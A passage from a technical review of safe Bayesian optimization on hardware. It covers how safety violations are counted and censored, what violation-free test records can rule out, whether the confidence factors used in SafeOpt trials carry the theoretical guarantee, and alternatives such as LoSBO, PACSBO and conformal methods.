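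Stenger and colleagues use a definition that applies to each noisy outcome, which comes closer to this practical concern but is harder to satisfy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, each of 30 trials needs a true margin of about 0.29 for all the outcomes to stay within the limit with 95% probability. No finite margin can rule out a bad outcome completely, because Gaussian noise has no maximum. Some researchers therefore require only that an outcome be safe with a stated probability, an approach that Avery and colleagues trace to work on SafeOpt from 2020.

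A paper should state whether the variation in its measurements came from the sensor or from the machine itself. Sensor noise makes readings near the safety limit exaggerate the danger. But if the machine's behavior varies, each reading past the limit records a real unsafe event, even when the average is safe and the theorem has not failed.

### Trials that leave no reading

At the proton accelerator, an interlock stopped the machine before the computer recorded the value that triggered it. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that the value reached a limit but the amount by which it exceeded the limit is unknown.

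Censoring can remove a violation from the count. If the protection system stops the computer from saving readings beyond the limit, a program that searches the saved data for such readings will find none, however many violations were attempted. The petrol engine's measuring system could have had the same effect, because it automatically retreated to a point inside the pressure limit.

An early stop also limits how many violations a run can contain. One accelerator run ended at its first interlock, after 110 steps, so it could not record a second. The motor kept running after each breach and could accumulate dozens. Comparing the accelerator run's rate of 0.9% (one interlock in 110 steps) with the motor's 7.8 breaches per 100 trials would therefore be misleading. For runs that end at the first violation, the number of steps before the stop is more informative than a rate.

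Missing readings also affect the search. Stenger and colleagues discuss them as "crash constraints", where each trial returns whether it succeeded and gives a performance value only if it did. If the software discards a failed trial, the GP has the same data as before, so a SafeOpt algorithm without random choices would certify the same settings as safe and select the same dangerous one again.

The review describes several remedies. The software can assign a fixed penalty to the failed trial, use the data from before the stop, insert an artificial reading based on a pessimistic GP prediction, or train a separate model to predict which settings will fail. A fixed penalty takes some care because it can create a sudden step between successful and failed settings, which a GP models poorly.

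Few hardware studies have combined these remedies with safe exploration. Stenger and colleagues list 16 hardware papers on safe exploration and five on crash constraints, with no paper in both lists. Most safe methods assume that an unsafe trial still returns a value the model can learn from. That assumption is least reliable on machines with good protection systems, where the most serious violations are the most likely to leave no reading.

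### Two machines with no violations

In one of the 2016 drone tests, the drone had to move one metre sideways under a linear controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that no setting tried in the 30 trials fell below the safety threshold. The search could easily have gone wrong, because positive gains were certain to cause a crash and gains below the starting values would also have made the drone unstable. The algorithm found a much better controller between these dangerous regions.

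The team defined safety in this run only by performance, so the drone was not to fly significantly worse than it had with the starting controller. A crash would also have failed this test, but the team set no separate limits on speed, tilt or rotation.

The drone also stayed within its limits in a second task, with a different controller and a cap on its angular velocity, and while flying in a circle. The team then raised its circling speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second, using data from the slower flights to decide which gains were safe. They do not give the number of trials in these later tests. The 30 clean flights are not the drone's full safety record, because they exclude a run in the same series that ended in a crash because its only limit was on tracking error.

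The second machine was the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) adjusted six gains that correct errors in the angles and speeds of the robot's joints. They started with roughly hand-tuned gains that were safe but performed poorly. The algorithm first tuned the gains for a trot, then used what it had learned to tune them for a crawl, a slower gait.

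The safety function was the smallest value, over the whole trial, of

$$v - \lVert \text{desired joint angles} - \text{actual joint angles} \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the largest squared error allowed. A single bad moment was therefore enough to make a trial unsafe. The team repeated the experiment three times and found no violations.

The number of trials is uncertain. Widmer and colleagues write that the algorithm found the best gains for both gaits in 50 learning steps, but the horizontal axis of their learning curve extends to 100. The three repetitions contained 150 trials if the 50 steps covered both gaits, or 300 if each gait took 50 steps.

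This zero also has a different meaning from the drone's. The robot's algorithm, a variant of SafeOpt called GoSafeOpt, alternated between ten trials inside the certified set and up to five outside it. In the outside trials, a backup controller could take over if the robot came too close to the limit. If the backup kept the robot within the limit, the trial did not count as a violation. The paper does not report how often this happened, so the zero may include trials in which the chosen gains were unsafe and the backup prevented a violation. The confidence factor was 16, compared with 2 on the drone, which made the search inside the certified set far more cautious. The zero is therefore evidence about the GP's intervals only in combination with the backup controller and the larger confidence factor.

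### How much a zero can rule out

A test with no violations does not show that the violation rate is zero. If each trial independently has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For the drone's 30 trials, this gives 9.5%. If the true rate were that high, one in twenty series of 30 trials would still have no violations. For a larger number of trials $n$, $3/n$ gives nearly the same answer.

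The same formula works for whole runs if $n$ is the number of runs and $p$ is the probability that a run contains at least one violation. This calculation is more relevant because the theorem is about runs, but its results are much weaker.

| Clean record | Highest rate of bad trials | Highest rate of bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, linear controller: 30 trials in 1 run | 9.5% | 95% |
| Four-legged robot, if 150 trials in 3 runs | 2.0% | 63% |
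| Four-legged robot, if 300 trials in 3 runs | 1.0% | 63% |
| Two-input synthetic function: 15,000 trials in 100 runs | 0.02% | 3.0% |

The last row comes from simulations run before the motor experiment, with no hardware involved. It is the only row with enough runs to support a claim that at least 95% of runs are safe.

To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs are safe, a team needs 29 safe runs in a row. Showing that at least 95% are safe takes 59, and showing 99% takes 299, at the same confidence. At 30 trials per run, the drone would have needed 870 flights to support the 90% claim and 8,970 to support the 99% claim. At 100 trials per run, the motor would have needed 2,900 trials to support the 90% claim. A team with one unsafe run cannot discard it and restart the count. It would need 46 runs in total, with no other failure, to support the 90% claim.

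These figures assume independence, which is doubtful for trials within a run because each trial depends on earlier readings and the risk changes as the search proceeds. The drone's last trials clustered around gains it had already flown safely, so they were less risky than the trials that extended the certified set. If only ten of the 30 flights had carried any real risk, the upper bound for those flights would be 26%. Independence is more plausible between runs that start from scratch, but the result applies only to the machine, starting point and model settings of the test. For example, 299 clean runs on one motor would be weak evidence about the safety of another motor with more friction.

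A clean record is also uninformative if an accurate model with the same settings would often produce violations and an inaccurate one would often produce none. If all 30 drone flights had been at the edge of the certified set, where an accurate GP allows a 2.3% risk of violation per flight, the chance of no violations would have been about 50%. The flights therefore could not show whether the actual risk was 2.3%, much lower or somewhat higher.

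A count of zero is more convincing if a search that ignores safety would probably have caused violations. In simulation, Widmer and colleagues ran GP-UCB, a standard method that ignores the constraint. It broke the limit in 4.7% of trials for the trot and 8% for the crawl, while all the safe methods had no violations. If an unconstrained search had a 4.7% risk per trial on the real robot, it would have a 24% chance of completing 30 trials without a violation, but only about a 0.07% chance of completing 150. The absence of violations on the robot would then be good evidence that the safety method made a difference.

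However, the 4.7% comes from a simulator where the team had added disturbances to destabilize the robot, and the rate on the real robot could be quite different. Running an unsafe search on the real machine would give a better comparison, but it risks the damage that the method is meant to prevent, so the motor team declined to do it. The accelerator team had an interlock and made the comparison at low current, so its runs without violations there are more informative than the one on the free-electron laser.

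### What papers report, and what they should

The evidence base is small. Of the 110 hardware papers in the September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues, 57 used ordinary Bayesian optimization without any extension and 16 dealt with safe exploration. In its discussion of safe methods, the review mentions violations in only one of these 16 papers, the one about the racing car. But the hockey robot, which is also among the 16, broke its limit too, so a paper's tests may have had violations even if the review mentions none.

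The review's checklist for reporting benchmark results covers the task, the range of settings, the number of trials and repetitions, the starting data, the details of the model and algorithm, the competing methods, the measures of success, the computing time and a statistical test. For control problems, it also includes checking how the machine moved, since a good score can hide bad behaviour. The checklist is designed for ordinary Bayesian optimization and has no entry for thresholds, violations or stopped trials. For searches with safety limits, the review says only that additional measures such as the number of violations "can be informative".

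That is too weak for a method whose main advantage is safety, but some of the general advice applies here. Stenger and colleagues recommend reporting the median and the spread over repetitions, because a few extreme runs can distort an average. For example, five runs with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 39 violations have the same average as five runs with 7, 8, 8, 8 and 8, but the first set has a median of 0 and four safe runs, while the second has a median of 8 and no safe runs. With so few runs, a paper can report all five counts.

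The review also recommends using the same starting data for all methods. Its own example, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, used 20 repetitions per method, compared with five on the motor, three on the four-legged robot and one in the drone's linear test. Even 20 runs without a violation would not rule out violations in 14% of runs. The review also lists as an open problem the need for a common understanding of what authors mean by safety, including whether they offer a guarantee or only cautious exploration.

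A usable report on a hardware test would contain at least the following:

- **The limits.** The report gives the value of each threshold, says whether it is hard or soft, and distinguishes warning levels from shutdown levels. If the algorithm used a stricter limit than the machine, the report gives both.
- **A count for every run.** This includes the number of trials, the number of trials with at least one breach, and the breaches of each threshold. Abandoned and preliminary runs belong in the list too.
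- **Interventions.** The report lists separately the trials stopped by an interlock, an operator or a backup controller, and says whether they count as violations.
- **The size of each breach.** If the protection system prevented a reading, the report says so instead of leaving the trial out.
- **The noise.** Before the search, the team repeats the starting setting several times and reports how much the readings vary, and whether the variation comes from the sensor or the machine. Stenger and colleagues already recommend such repetitions for choosing the model's noise level.
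- **The promise under test.** The report gives the confidence factor, the failure probability and the model settings, and says whether the team fixed them before the first trial or changed them after seeing results.
- **A comparison.** An unconstrained search, in simulation if the machine is too fragile, shows how often violations would have occurred without the safety method.

For the motor experiment, the counts would fit in a table with 30 rows, one for each run of each method.

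## Did the confidence intervals used on hardware carry the guarantee?

A safety violation on hardware can be one of the rare failures that $\delta$ permits only if the search used a confidence factor large enough for the theorem. Users set this factor before the first trial, so it is easier to check than the theorem's other premises. In hardware tests of SafeOpt, they usually chose a small round number instead of calculating the factor from $\delta$, and the theorem does not cover searches run that way.

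### The factor that the theorem needs

Several versions of the formula exist. Fiedler and colleagues recommend one that follows from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, because a computer can evaluate it from the data after every trial. After $n$ readings, the factor is

$$\beta_n = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I + \frac{K_n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\right) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

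$B$ is the user's upper bound on the RKHS norm of the safety function. A GP pulls its prediction towards the prior mean where data are scarce, so its errors are larger for functions far from that mean. $B$ covers these errors, which would remain even if the sensor had no noise. Each unit of $B$ widens the interval by one posterior standard deviation on each side.

The fraction $R/\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the scale of the real noise divided by the scale assumed in the model. It is 1 if the two match. If the real noise is twice as large as assumed, the second term doubles.

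The logarithm of the determinant measures how much information the readings give about the function. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a single reading gives 4.6. Ten readings of the same setting give 6.9, because they mostly repeat one another. Ten readings at settings too far apart for their values to be correlated give 46. The factor therefore grows during a run, and faster if the search spreads out.

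The failure probability $\delta$ sits inside a logarithm and a square root, so a stricter promise costs little. Suppose the norm bound is 2, the noise scales match, $\delta$ is 0.01 and the log-determinant is 10. Then

$$\beta = 2 + \sqrt{10 + 9.2} \approx 6.4$$

Lowering $\delta$ to 0.001 raises the factor only to 6.9, but a norm bound of 10 raises it to 14.4. (In the preprint of their paper, Fiedler and colleagues left out a square root on the determinant, which would turn the 6.4 into 7.4.)

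Using a factor of 6.4 instead of 2 changes which settings the machine may try. For example, if a setting's predicted value is 0.5 above the threshold and its posterior standard deviation is 0.2, a factor of 2 puts the lower bound 0.1 above the threshold, and the search certifies the setting. The search rejects the same setting with a factor of 6.4, because the lower bound is then 0.78 below the threshold. The standard deviation would have to be below about 0.08 for the setting to be certified with the larger factor.

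The larger factor also slows early exploration. In the invented example from the first section, the starting setting gave a reading of 2, and a factor of 2 certifies every setting within 0.61 length scales of it. With a norm bound of 3 and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the formula gives a factor of 6.7, and the certified distance shrinks to 0.17 length scales. The first certified region would then have about a thirteenth of the area for two gains and about a two-thousandth of the volume for six.

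This explains much of the appeal of small constants. Older formulas were even worse. The one in the original SafeOpt paper contains large numerical constants, and a later one replaces the log-determinant with the most information that readings at any choice of settings could have provided. According to Fiedler and colleagues, such bounds can stop a search from exploring at all. Mathematicians are still tightening them. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025), for example, derives a tighter error bound for Gaussian noise.

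The formula gives a factor large enough for every function with a norm up to $B$. A particular function may well stay inside narrower intervals, so a search with a smaller factor can still be safe.

### The constants in use

As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew in 2024, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, usually a constant. The drone team used 2, and Kirschner and colleagues used 1 on the accelerators. Fiedler and colleagues also list a factor of 3 for GoSafe, a robot-learning method from 2021, and 4 for its successor GoSafeOpt. Widmer and colleagues used 16 on their four-legged robot.

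In the worked example, the second term of the formula alone is 4.4, so the constants from 1 to 4 would be too small there even if the norm were zero. A factor of 2 is too small even with no data, because the formula gives 2.4 for a $\delta$ of 0.05 when the norm is zero and the noise scales match. The factor of 16 used on the four-legged robot would be large enough for any norm up to 11.6, given the worked example's $\delta$ and log-determinant. It may have carried the guarantee, but nobody can confirm this without knowing the norm.

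Berkenkamp and colleagues defended their constant by arguing that a fixed factor roughly bounds the failure probability of each trial, whereas the theorem bounds it for the whole run. Their argument assumes that the safety function is a random draw from the GP. Under that assumption, a setting at the edge of the certified set has the 2.3% risk calculated earlier for a factor of 2. With a fixed factor, the user doesn't need a norm bound, and the search can move at a useful speed.

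This risk is reasonable for one trial, but it accumulates over many. The table shows the accumulated risk under an accurate model, assuming that every trial is exactly at the edge of the certified set and that the risks are independent.

| Confidence factor | Risk per trial | At least one violation in 30 trials | At least one in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 90% |
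| 3 | 0.13% | 4% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Real searches are safer than this because they spend many trials well inside the certified set, and because neighbouring settings tend to be safe or unsafe together. Still, the defence does not justify a factor of 2 for a long run, since keeping the total risk of 100 trials at the edge of the set to 1% would take a factor of about 3.7. The proton accelerator search used a factor of 1, which leaves a 16% risk for each trial at the edge even if the model is accurate. That search did not meet the theorem's premises, so the interlock trip is not evidence against the theorem.

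A separate problem is that the 2.3% is an average over functions drawn at random from the GP, while each machine has one fixed safety function. The search might never cross the limit on one machine and cross it in a third of all runs on another. Repeating the search on the second machine would not bring its rate down to 2.3%.

### What small factors do in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues measured how large this spread can be. They ran all their experiments in simulation, which let them repeat each search thousands of times and know for certain whether a trial was unsafe. Their experiments on SafeOpt used functions of a single input.

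They first tested the intervals without any search. They generated 100 functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings at random inputs, fitted a GP with the correct kernel and noise level, and checked whether an interval of two standard deviations contained the function everywhere. On average, the interval missed some part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was large, at 3,882, so the interval failed in most data sets for some functions and in very few for others.

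A confidence interval that misses the true value causes no violation if the search never evaluates that point, so the team then ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, which made a good part of the input range unsafe. They gave the algorithm the correct kernel and noise level, and a limit on the slope 10% above the true maximum. Only the confidence factor, fixed at 2, had no theoretical justification. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included a safety violation.

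The team chose this function because the search failed on it so often. That is a fair way to test the guarantee, since the theorem must hold for every function that meets its premises, but the 29% rate is well above the average across all 100 functions, which was just under 4%.

On the same difficult function, the team replaced the constant with the calculated factor, using the true norm of 10 and a $\delta$ of 0.01. None of the 10,000 runs contained a violation. When they instead used a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, 1,338 runs contained violations. A valid guarantee would have allowed about 100.

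The next table gives the results over all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each. In the last column, 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the highest value of the function.

| Confidence factor | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Calculated, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
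| Calculated, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Calculated, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

In the second row, the average rate of 0.86% is below the $\delta$ of 1%, yet the worst function exceeded that limit thirteenfold. A team that tests a method on many machines and reports only the average could miss a machine on which the method fails regularly.

With the correct norm, almost a third of the runs never got started, because the intervals were so wide that the algorithm could certify nothing useful around the starting point. Someone who tunes controllers for a living would probably abandon such a tool and go back to a factor of 2.

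It is unclear how far these rates carry over to hardware. The simulated functions all had a norm of 10, and nobody knows whether the safety function of a motor or a drone has a norm of 3 or 300. Real searches also have errors in the kernel and the noise model, which the simulations excluded. The simulations do show that a factor of 2 can produce frequent violations even when everything else is right. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt and related algorithms, as used in practice, behave cautiously but do not ensure that hard safety constraints are met.

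### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers cannot fix this by using the formula with a good value for $B$, because they have no way to find one. If every trial must be safe, they cannot first try several values and keep the one that causes no accidents. They have to choose $B$ before the first trial, using only what they already know about the machine.

Experimenters may know a robot's top speed, the force its motors can produce and roughly how strongly it reacts to a change in a gain. No known method converts such facts into an upper bound on an RKHS norm. There are several exact expressions for the norm, but each requires knowing the function itself. One weights the function's frequency content to penalize rapid oscillation, which helps intuition. Others use the function's exact values at a finite number of points, and in practice they give lower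 bounds.

Readings from the machine also give only a lower bound on the norm. If the prior standard deviation is 1, a true value of 2 at any setting means the norm is at least 2. The norm could still be 200, because the function may have a deep, narrow dip between the settings tried so far.

Choosing a very large $B$ for safety does not work either. In the simulations, even doubling the correct value worsened the results. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody can say what value would be cautious in a given case, since engineers have no intuition for the scale of $B$. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, written for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot at present be made reliably safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this bound.

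*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem, in which a system's distance from its target is multiplied by a number $a$ at every time step. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk to 0.005% of its initial value if $a = 0.9999$, but has grown to 22,000 times its initial value if $a = 1.0001$. A safety function that depends on this distance changes enormously over a tiny change in $a$, so its norm is huge. The steep part lies in the region that the search must avoid, but a norm for the whole range has to include it.

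### Replacing the norm with a maximum slope

Fiedler and colleagues proposed an algorithm that needs no norm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It relies on two other numbers: a Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the steepest slope the safety function can have, and a bound $E$ on the size of any measurement error. After a reading $y_n$ at setting $a_n$, LoSBO certifies every setting $a$ for which

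$$y_n - E - L\,\lVert a - a_n\rVert \ge h$$

If the error bound $E$ and the slope limit $L$ are correct, the true value at $a_n$ is at least $y_n - E$ and falls by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so every certified setting is certain to be safe. For a reading of 2, a threshold of 0, an error bound of 0.2 and a slope limit of 3, settings up to 0.6 away from $a_n$ are certified.

The GP still chooses which certified setting to try next, but its intervals no longer affect safety. The user can set the confidence factor to 2, or change it during the run, and risk only a slower search. Over the same 100 simulated functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than SafeOpt with any of the factors in the table. There is no proof that LoSBO will eventually find the best reachable setting, though the team never saw it fail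 to explore.

Noisy readings of safe settings just above the threshold could still cause false alarms. To avoid them, Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling $E$ in the formula, which somewhat reduces how far the algorithm can explore.

A limit on the slope is easier to interpret than a limit on the norm, and engineers can sometimes derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. It still has to be correct, though, and measuring it on the machine would require trials that are safe before the limit is known. Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. Their example of a system on the verge of instability supports them, since the slope there is as extreme as the norm. The error bound is also a stronger assumption than sub-Gaussian noise, because Gaussian noise has no maximum size and no finite $E$ covers it completely.

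*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) reports the first hardware test of the idea. It extended LoSBO to several safety functions and tuned the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. Each trial was one lap of a test track at up to about 55 kilometres per hour, and the car had to stay within two metres of its planned path. On a straight, the software also simulated a one-metre deviation from the path, and the car had to respond by turning at less than 0.2 radians per second. The second limit was meant to catch controllers that follow curves well but swerve from side to side on a straight.

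The team first tuned one parameter in 15 trials, then all three in 13. No trial broke either limit. Their performance measure improved by 70% from its starting value in the first experiment, and by another 28% from its starting value in the second.

The slope limits came from expert knowledge and simulation. With every parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, the team used a slope limit of 4 for the distance from the path in the first experiment and 10 in the second. If the error bound was 0.1 metres, as in their simulations, a lap with a metre to spare would certify settings as safe up to 0.225 away with the first value and 0.09 with the second. The team used 1.5 for the rate of turning on the car, half the value of 3 from the simulation study. The theorem's guarantee depends on these values, which may be well chosen but are still judgements.

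The test also broke a premise of the guarantee, because a fault in the communication protocol sent false readings to the optimizer. The team recovered the correct readings from the logs only afterwards. Menn and colleagues regard the absence of safety violations as a sign of robustness, but a transmission error larger than $E$ would lie outside the theorem, and a falsely high reading could have led the optimizer to certify a dangerous setting as safe.

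In their simulations, ordinary SafeOpt with several constraints also had no violations in 100 runs of each version of the task, so an unsupported confidence-interval factor was good enough for this controller and these limits. The 28 laps without a violation show that LoSBO can improve a real controller with plausible slope limits, but not that it was safer than SafeOpt would have been.

A method called CoLSafe also relies on a known slope, and it drops the GP altogether. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, predict the value at a setting by averaging the readings within a fixed distance $\lambda$, with weights from a simple kernel. Where these weights add up to a total $W$ greater than 1, the error of a single safety function stays below

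$$L\lambda + \frac{2\sigma}{W}\sqrt{W\,\ln\frac{D\sqrt{1+W}}{\delta}}$$

with $\sigma$ for the noise scale and $D$ for the number of candidate settings. The first term covers the change in the function over the averaging distance, and no amount of data reduces it. The second covers noise and shrinks as readings accumulate nearby. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds for all candidates and all trials at once. It needs sub-Gaussian noise, as SafeOpt does, and a correct $L$ in place of the norm.

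The team mainly wanted speed. In a simulation with 410 trials, SafeOpt took about an hour on a laptop to choose the last setting, while CoLSafe took 12 seconds. However, SafeOpt eventually certified a larger region.

On hardware, Baumann and colleagues used CoLSafe to tune three stiffness gains of a seven-joint Franka robot arm, which had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Tuning started from the manufacturer's gains, and CoLSafe had no failures. They used a slope limit of 1.75 and an averaging distance of 0.5, so the first term of the error allowance was already 0.875. This wide allowance may have kept the arm far from its limits. They don't report the total number of trials, which limits what the lack of failures can rule out.

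### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but estimates it during the search. It starts with the norm of the posterior mean, which is easy to compute. This value is usually below the norm of the true function and approaches it as readings fill the range. A small neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, predicts the true norm from this value and the density of the readings.

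The predicted norm alone gives no guarantee, so the algorithm checks it. It generates many random functions that match the readings to within the noise and calculates their norms. If the prediction doesn't exceed their average norm by a statistical margin, the algorithm raises it. For a test function with a norm of 1, the minimum allowed was 5.71 after five readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The search is therefore most cautious at the start and becomes less so as readings accumulate.

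The check is valid only if the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions for which this is false. The assumption is most likely to fail when the true norm is very large, there are few readings and the user allows too little variety in the random functions. Every hardware search begins with few readings, so the assumption is least reliable when the machine first tries untested settings.

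The team tried the method on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor keeps a rod upright by swinging the horizontal arm that holds it. They tuned two gains and limited the rod's angle from vertical. No failure occurred in 15 samples. At that stage they had proved a guarantee for the norm estimate but left a safety proof for the complete algorithm to later work.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues supplied that proof in 2025 for an improved version of the algorithm. It generates 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm, discards a limited number of the largest and uses the largest remaining norm as $B$, unless the neural network predicts a higher one. With the values the team chose, it may discard nearly 80 functions. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the settings already tried, so a steep drop far outside the safe region, as in the unstable system described above, no longer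 widens the intervals within it.

The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence at least $1-\kappa$, every trial in the run is safe with probability at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$, where $\gamma$ is the accepted chance of underestimating the norm. The team set $\kappa$ and $\delta$ to 0.01 and $\gamma$ to 0.1, which gives a probability of 89%, compared with the 99% that $\delta$ alone would suggest. Even if every assumption holds, about one run in nine may contain a violation.

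The proof also assumes that the norm of the real safety function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to justify, because the real function is fixed and nobody can draw samples from whatever process produced it. In effect, the user replaces a guess about one number with a belief about what kind of function the machine has. Unlike the guess, the belief can be informed by data, but it can still be wrong if the machine's safety function is unusual.

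In a test with 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm for two of them, well within the permitted 10%. The test favoured the method because the team had built these functions from random kernel functions, just as the algorithm builds its own. On a real Furuta pendulum, the method tuned two gains in 30 trials, all of them safe, and improved the controller considerably, but a single run cannot confirm a guarantee about 89% of runs.

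### Accepting a known rate of violations

The remaining reply no longer aims to avoid every violation. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) lets the user choose a tolerated share $\alpha$ of unsafe trials. Online conformal prediction adjusts a model's intervals according to how often they have recently been wrong. Here it makes the search more or less cautious after every trial, as in the method of Avery and colleagues.

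If the readings contain no noise, the share of unsafe trials at the end of the run is at most $\alpha$, with certainty. With noisy readings, the algorithm sometimes cannot tell whether a trial was safe. It then adds a safety margin, and the promise becomes

$$P(\text{share of unsafe trials} \le \alpha) \ge 1-\delta$$

Neither version assumes anything about the shape of the safety function, so the user doesn't need a bound on its norm or slope, or the correct kernel. Those are the assumptions that are hardest to check on hardware. The user needs only a safe starting point and, in the noisy case, a bound on how often large errors occur.

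The drawback is that $\alpha$ must be greater than zero, and for short runs it may have to be fairly large. In a run of 30 trials, an $\alpha$ of 5% allows one violation. An $\alpha$ of 1% allows none, and without any assumption about the function, the only way to ensure that is to stay within the settings already known to be safe. The violation rate also doesn't account for severity, so a sluggish motor response and a crashed drone each count as one violation.

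Zhang and colleagues evaluated the method on synthetic functions and real-world data, so their work, like that of Avery and colleagues, adds no evidence from hardware tests. The method would suit the electric motor, where most limits were soft and a team could reasonably accept a few slow responses in every hundred trials. A hard limit on current would rule it out, because the first violation might destroy the motor.

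## How do kernel settings, fitted or chosen by hand, lead to violations?

A correctly calculated confidence factor gives no protection if the standard deviation it multiplies is too small. The simulations that tested the factor gave the algorithm the correct kernel and noise level, which nobody knows for a real machine. Users must choose the length scale, prior variance and noise variance by hand or fit them to the readings.

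### How the three settings move the edge

Suppose the search has one noise-free reading at the starting setting, at a height $y$ above the threshold, and the prior mean lies on the threshold. With the squared exponential kernel, $k = \kappa^2 e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}$, where $d$ is the distance between two settings and $\ell$ the length scale, the model predicts a height of $y\,e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}$ at distance $d$, with a standard deviation of $\kappa\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}$. The lower confidence bound meets the threshold at

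$$d_{\max} = \ell\,\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\frac{y^2}{\beta^2\kappa^2}\right)}$$

If the reading is two prior standard deviations above the threshold and $\beta$ is 2, the fraction equals 1 and $d_{\max}$ is $0.83\,\ell$, so a single reading is enough to certify every setting within that distance as safe.

A length scale set to twice its true value doubles that distance. With six gains, as on the electric motor, it multiplies the certified volume by $2^6 = 64$, so 63 of every 64 certified settings lie outside the set that a correct model would certify. The table shows the effect of this and other errors on the same example. Distances are in units of the true length scale, and the last column gives the real risk at the edge for a function drawn from the correct GP.

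| What the model assumes | Certified distance | Volume with six gains | Risk at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct settings | 0.83 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Length scale twice too long | 1.67 | 64 | 30% |
| Prior standard deviation half the true value | 1.27 | 12.5 | 16% |
| Length scale half the true value | 0.42 | 1/64 | 0.0002% |
| Prior standard deviation twice the true value | 0.47 | 1/30 | 0.003% |

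In the formula, the prior standard deviation $\kappa$ appears only in the product $\beta\kappa$, where $\beta$ is the confidence factor. When readings are noise-free, halving $\kappa$ therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A team that calculates $\beta = 6$ but sets $\kappa$ to a third of its proper value has in effect used $\beta = 2$.

The length scale and the prior variance can also partly compensate for each other. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that the steepest slope likely under the model depends on $\kappa/\ell$, the ratio of the prior standard deviation to the length scale. Doubling the length scale or halving the prior standard deviation halves that slope. A safety function that falls more steeply than this will cross the threshold inside the certified set.

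The noise variance determines how much weight the model gives each reading. If the noise has a standard deviation half as large as $\kappa$, a correct model certifies settings only within 0.60 length scales of the same reading. A model with the noise variance wrongly set to zero still certifies settings up to 0.83 length scales away. With six gains, that region has about seven times the volume.

### Fitting the settings during the search

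The usual way to set hyperparameters is to let a program find the values that make the readings most probable. This is maximum-likelihood fitting. For $n$ readings, the program maximizes

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\,y^\top(K_n+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2I)^{-1}y \;-\; \tfrac12\ln\det(K_n+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2I) \;-\; \tfrac n2\ln 2\pi$$

The first term penalizes a poor fit to the readings. The second penalizes a model flexible enough to fit many other sets of readings equally well, so it favours long length scales unless they fit the data poorly. This trade-off often works well when there are many readings spread over the whole range.

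Fitting the length scale can fail completely at the start of a safe search, when there are only a few readings, taken close together. Suppose two trials both return a reading of 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the program fits only the length scale, with $\kappa$ fixed at 1. The likelihood keeps rising as the length scale grows, so the best fit is an infinite length scale, which makes the model a constant function. Its lower bound with $\beta = 2$ is about 1.85 at every setting, so the search certifies the entire range as safe, including gains that would crash the machine.

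The fitted length scale is infinite whenever the two readings differ by less than about 1.4 noise standard deviations. If the true function is a draw from the GP, this happens 22% of the time when the trials are half a true length scale apart, and 59% of the time when they are a tenth of a length scale apart. A more cautious search, which starts with trials closer together, is therefore more likely to get a model that underestimates how quickly the function changes.

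The data do not rule out the correct length scale in such a case. If the two settings are half a true length scale apart, the infinite length scale is only about four times as likely as the true one. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) points out that short and long length scales often explain a small data set about equally well. Maximum likelihood keeps only the best value, even if others are nearly as good.

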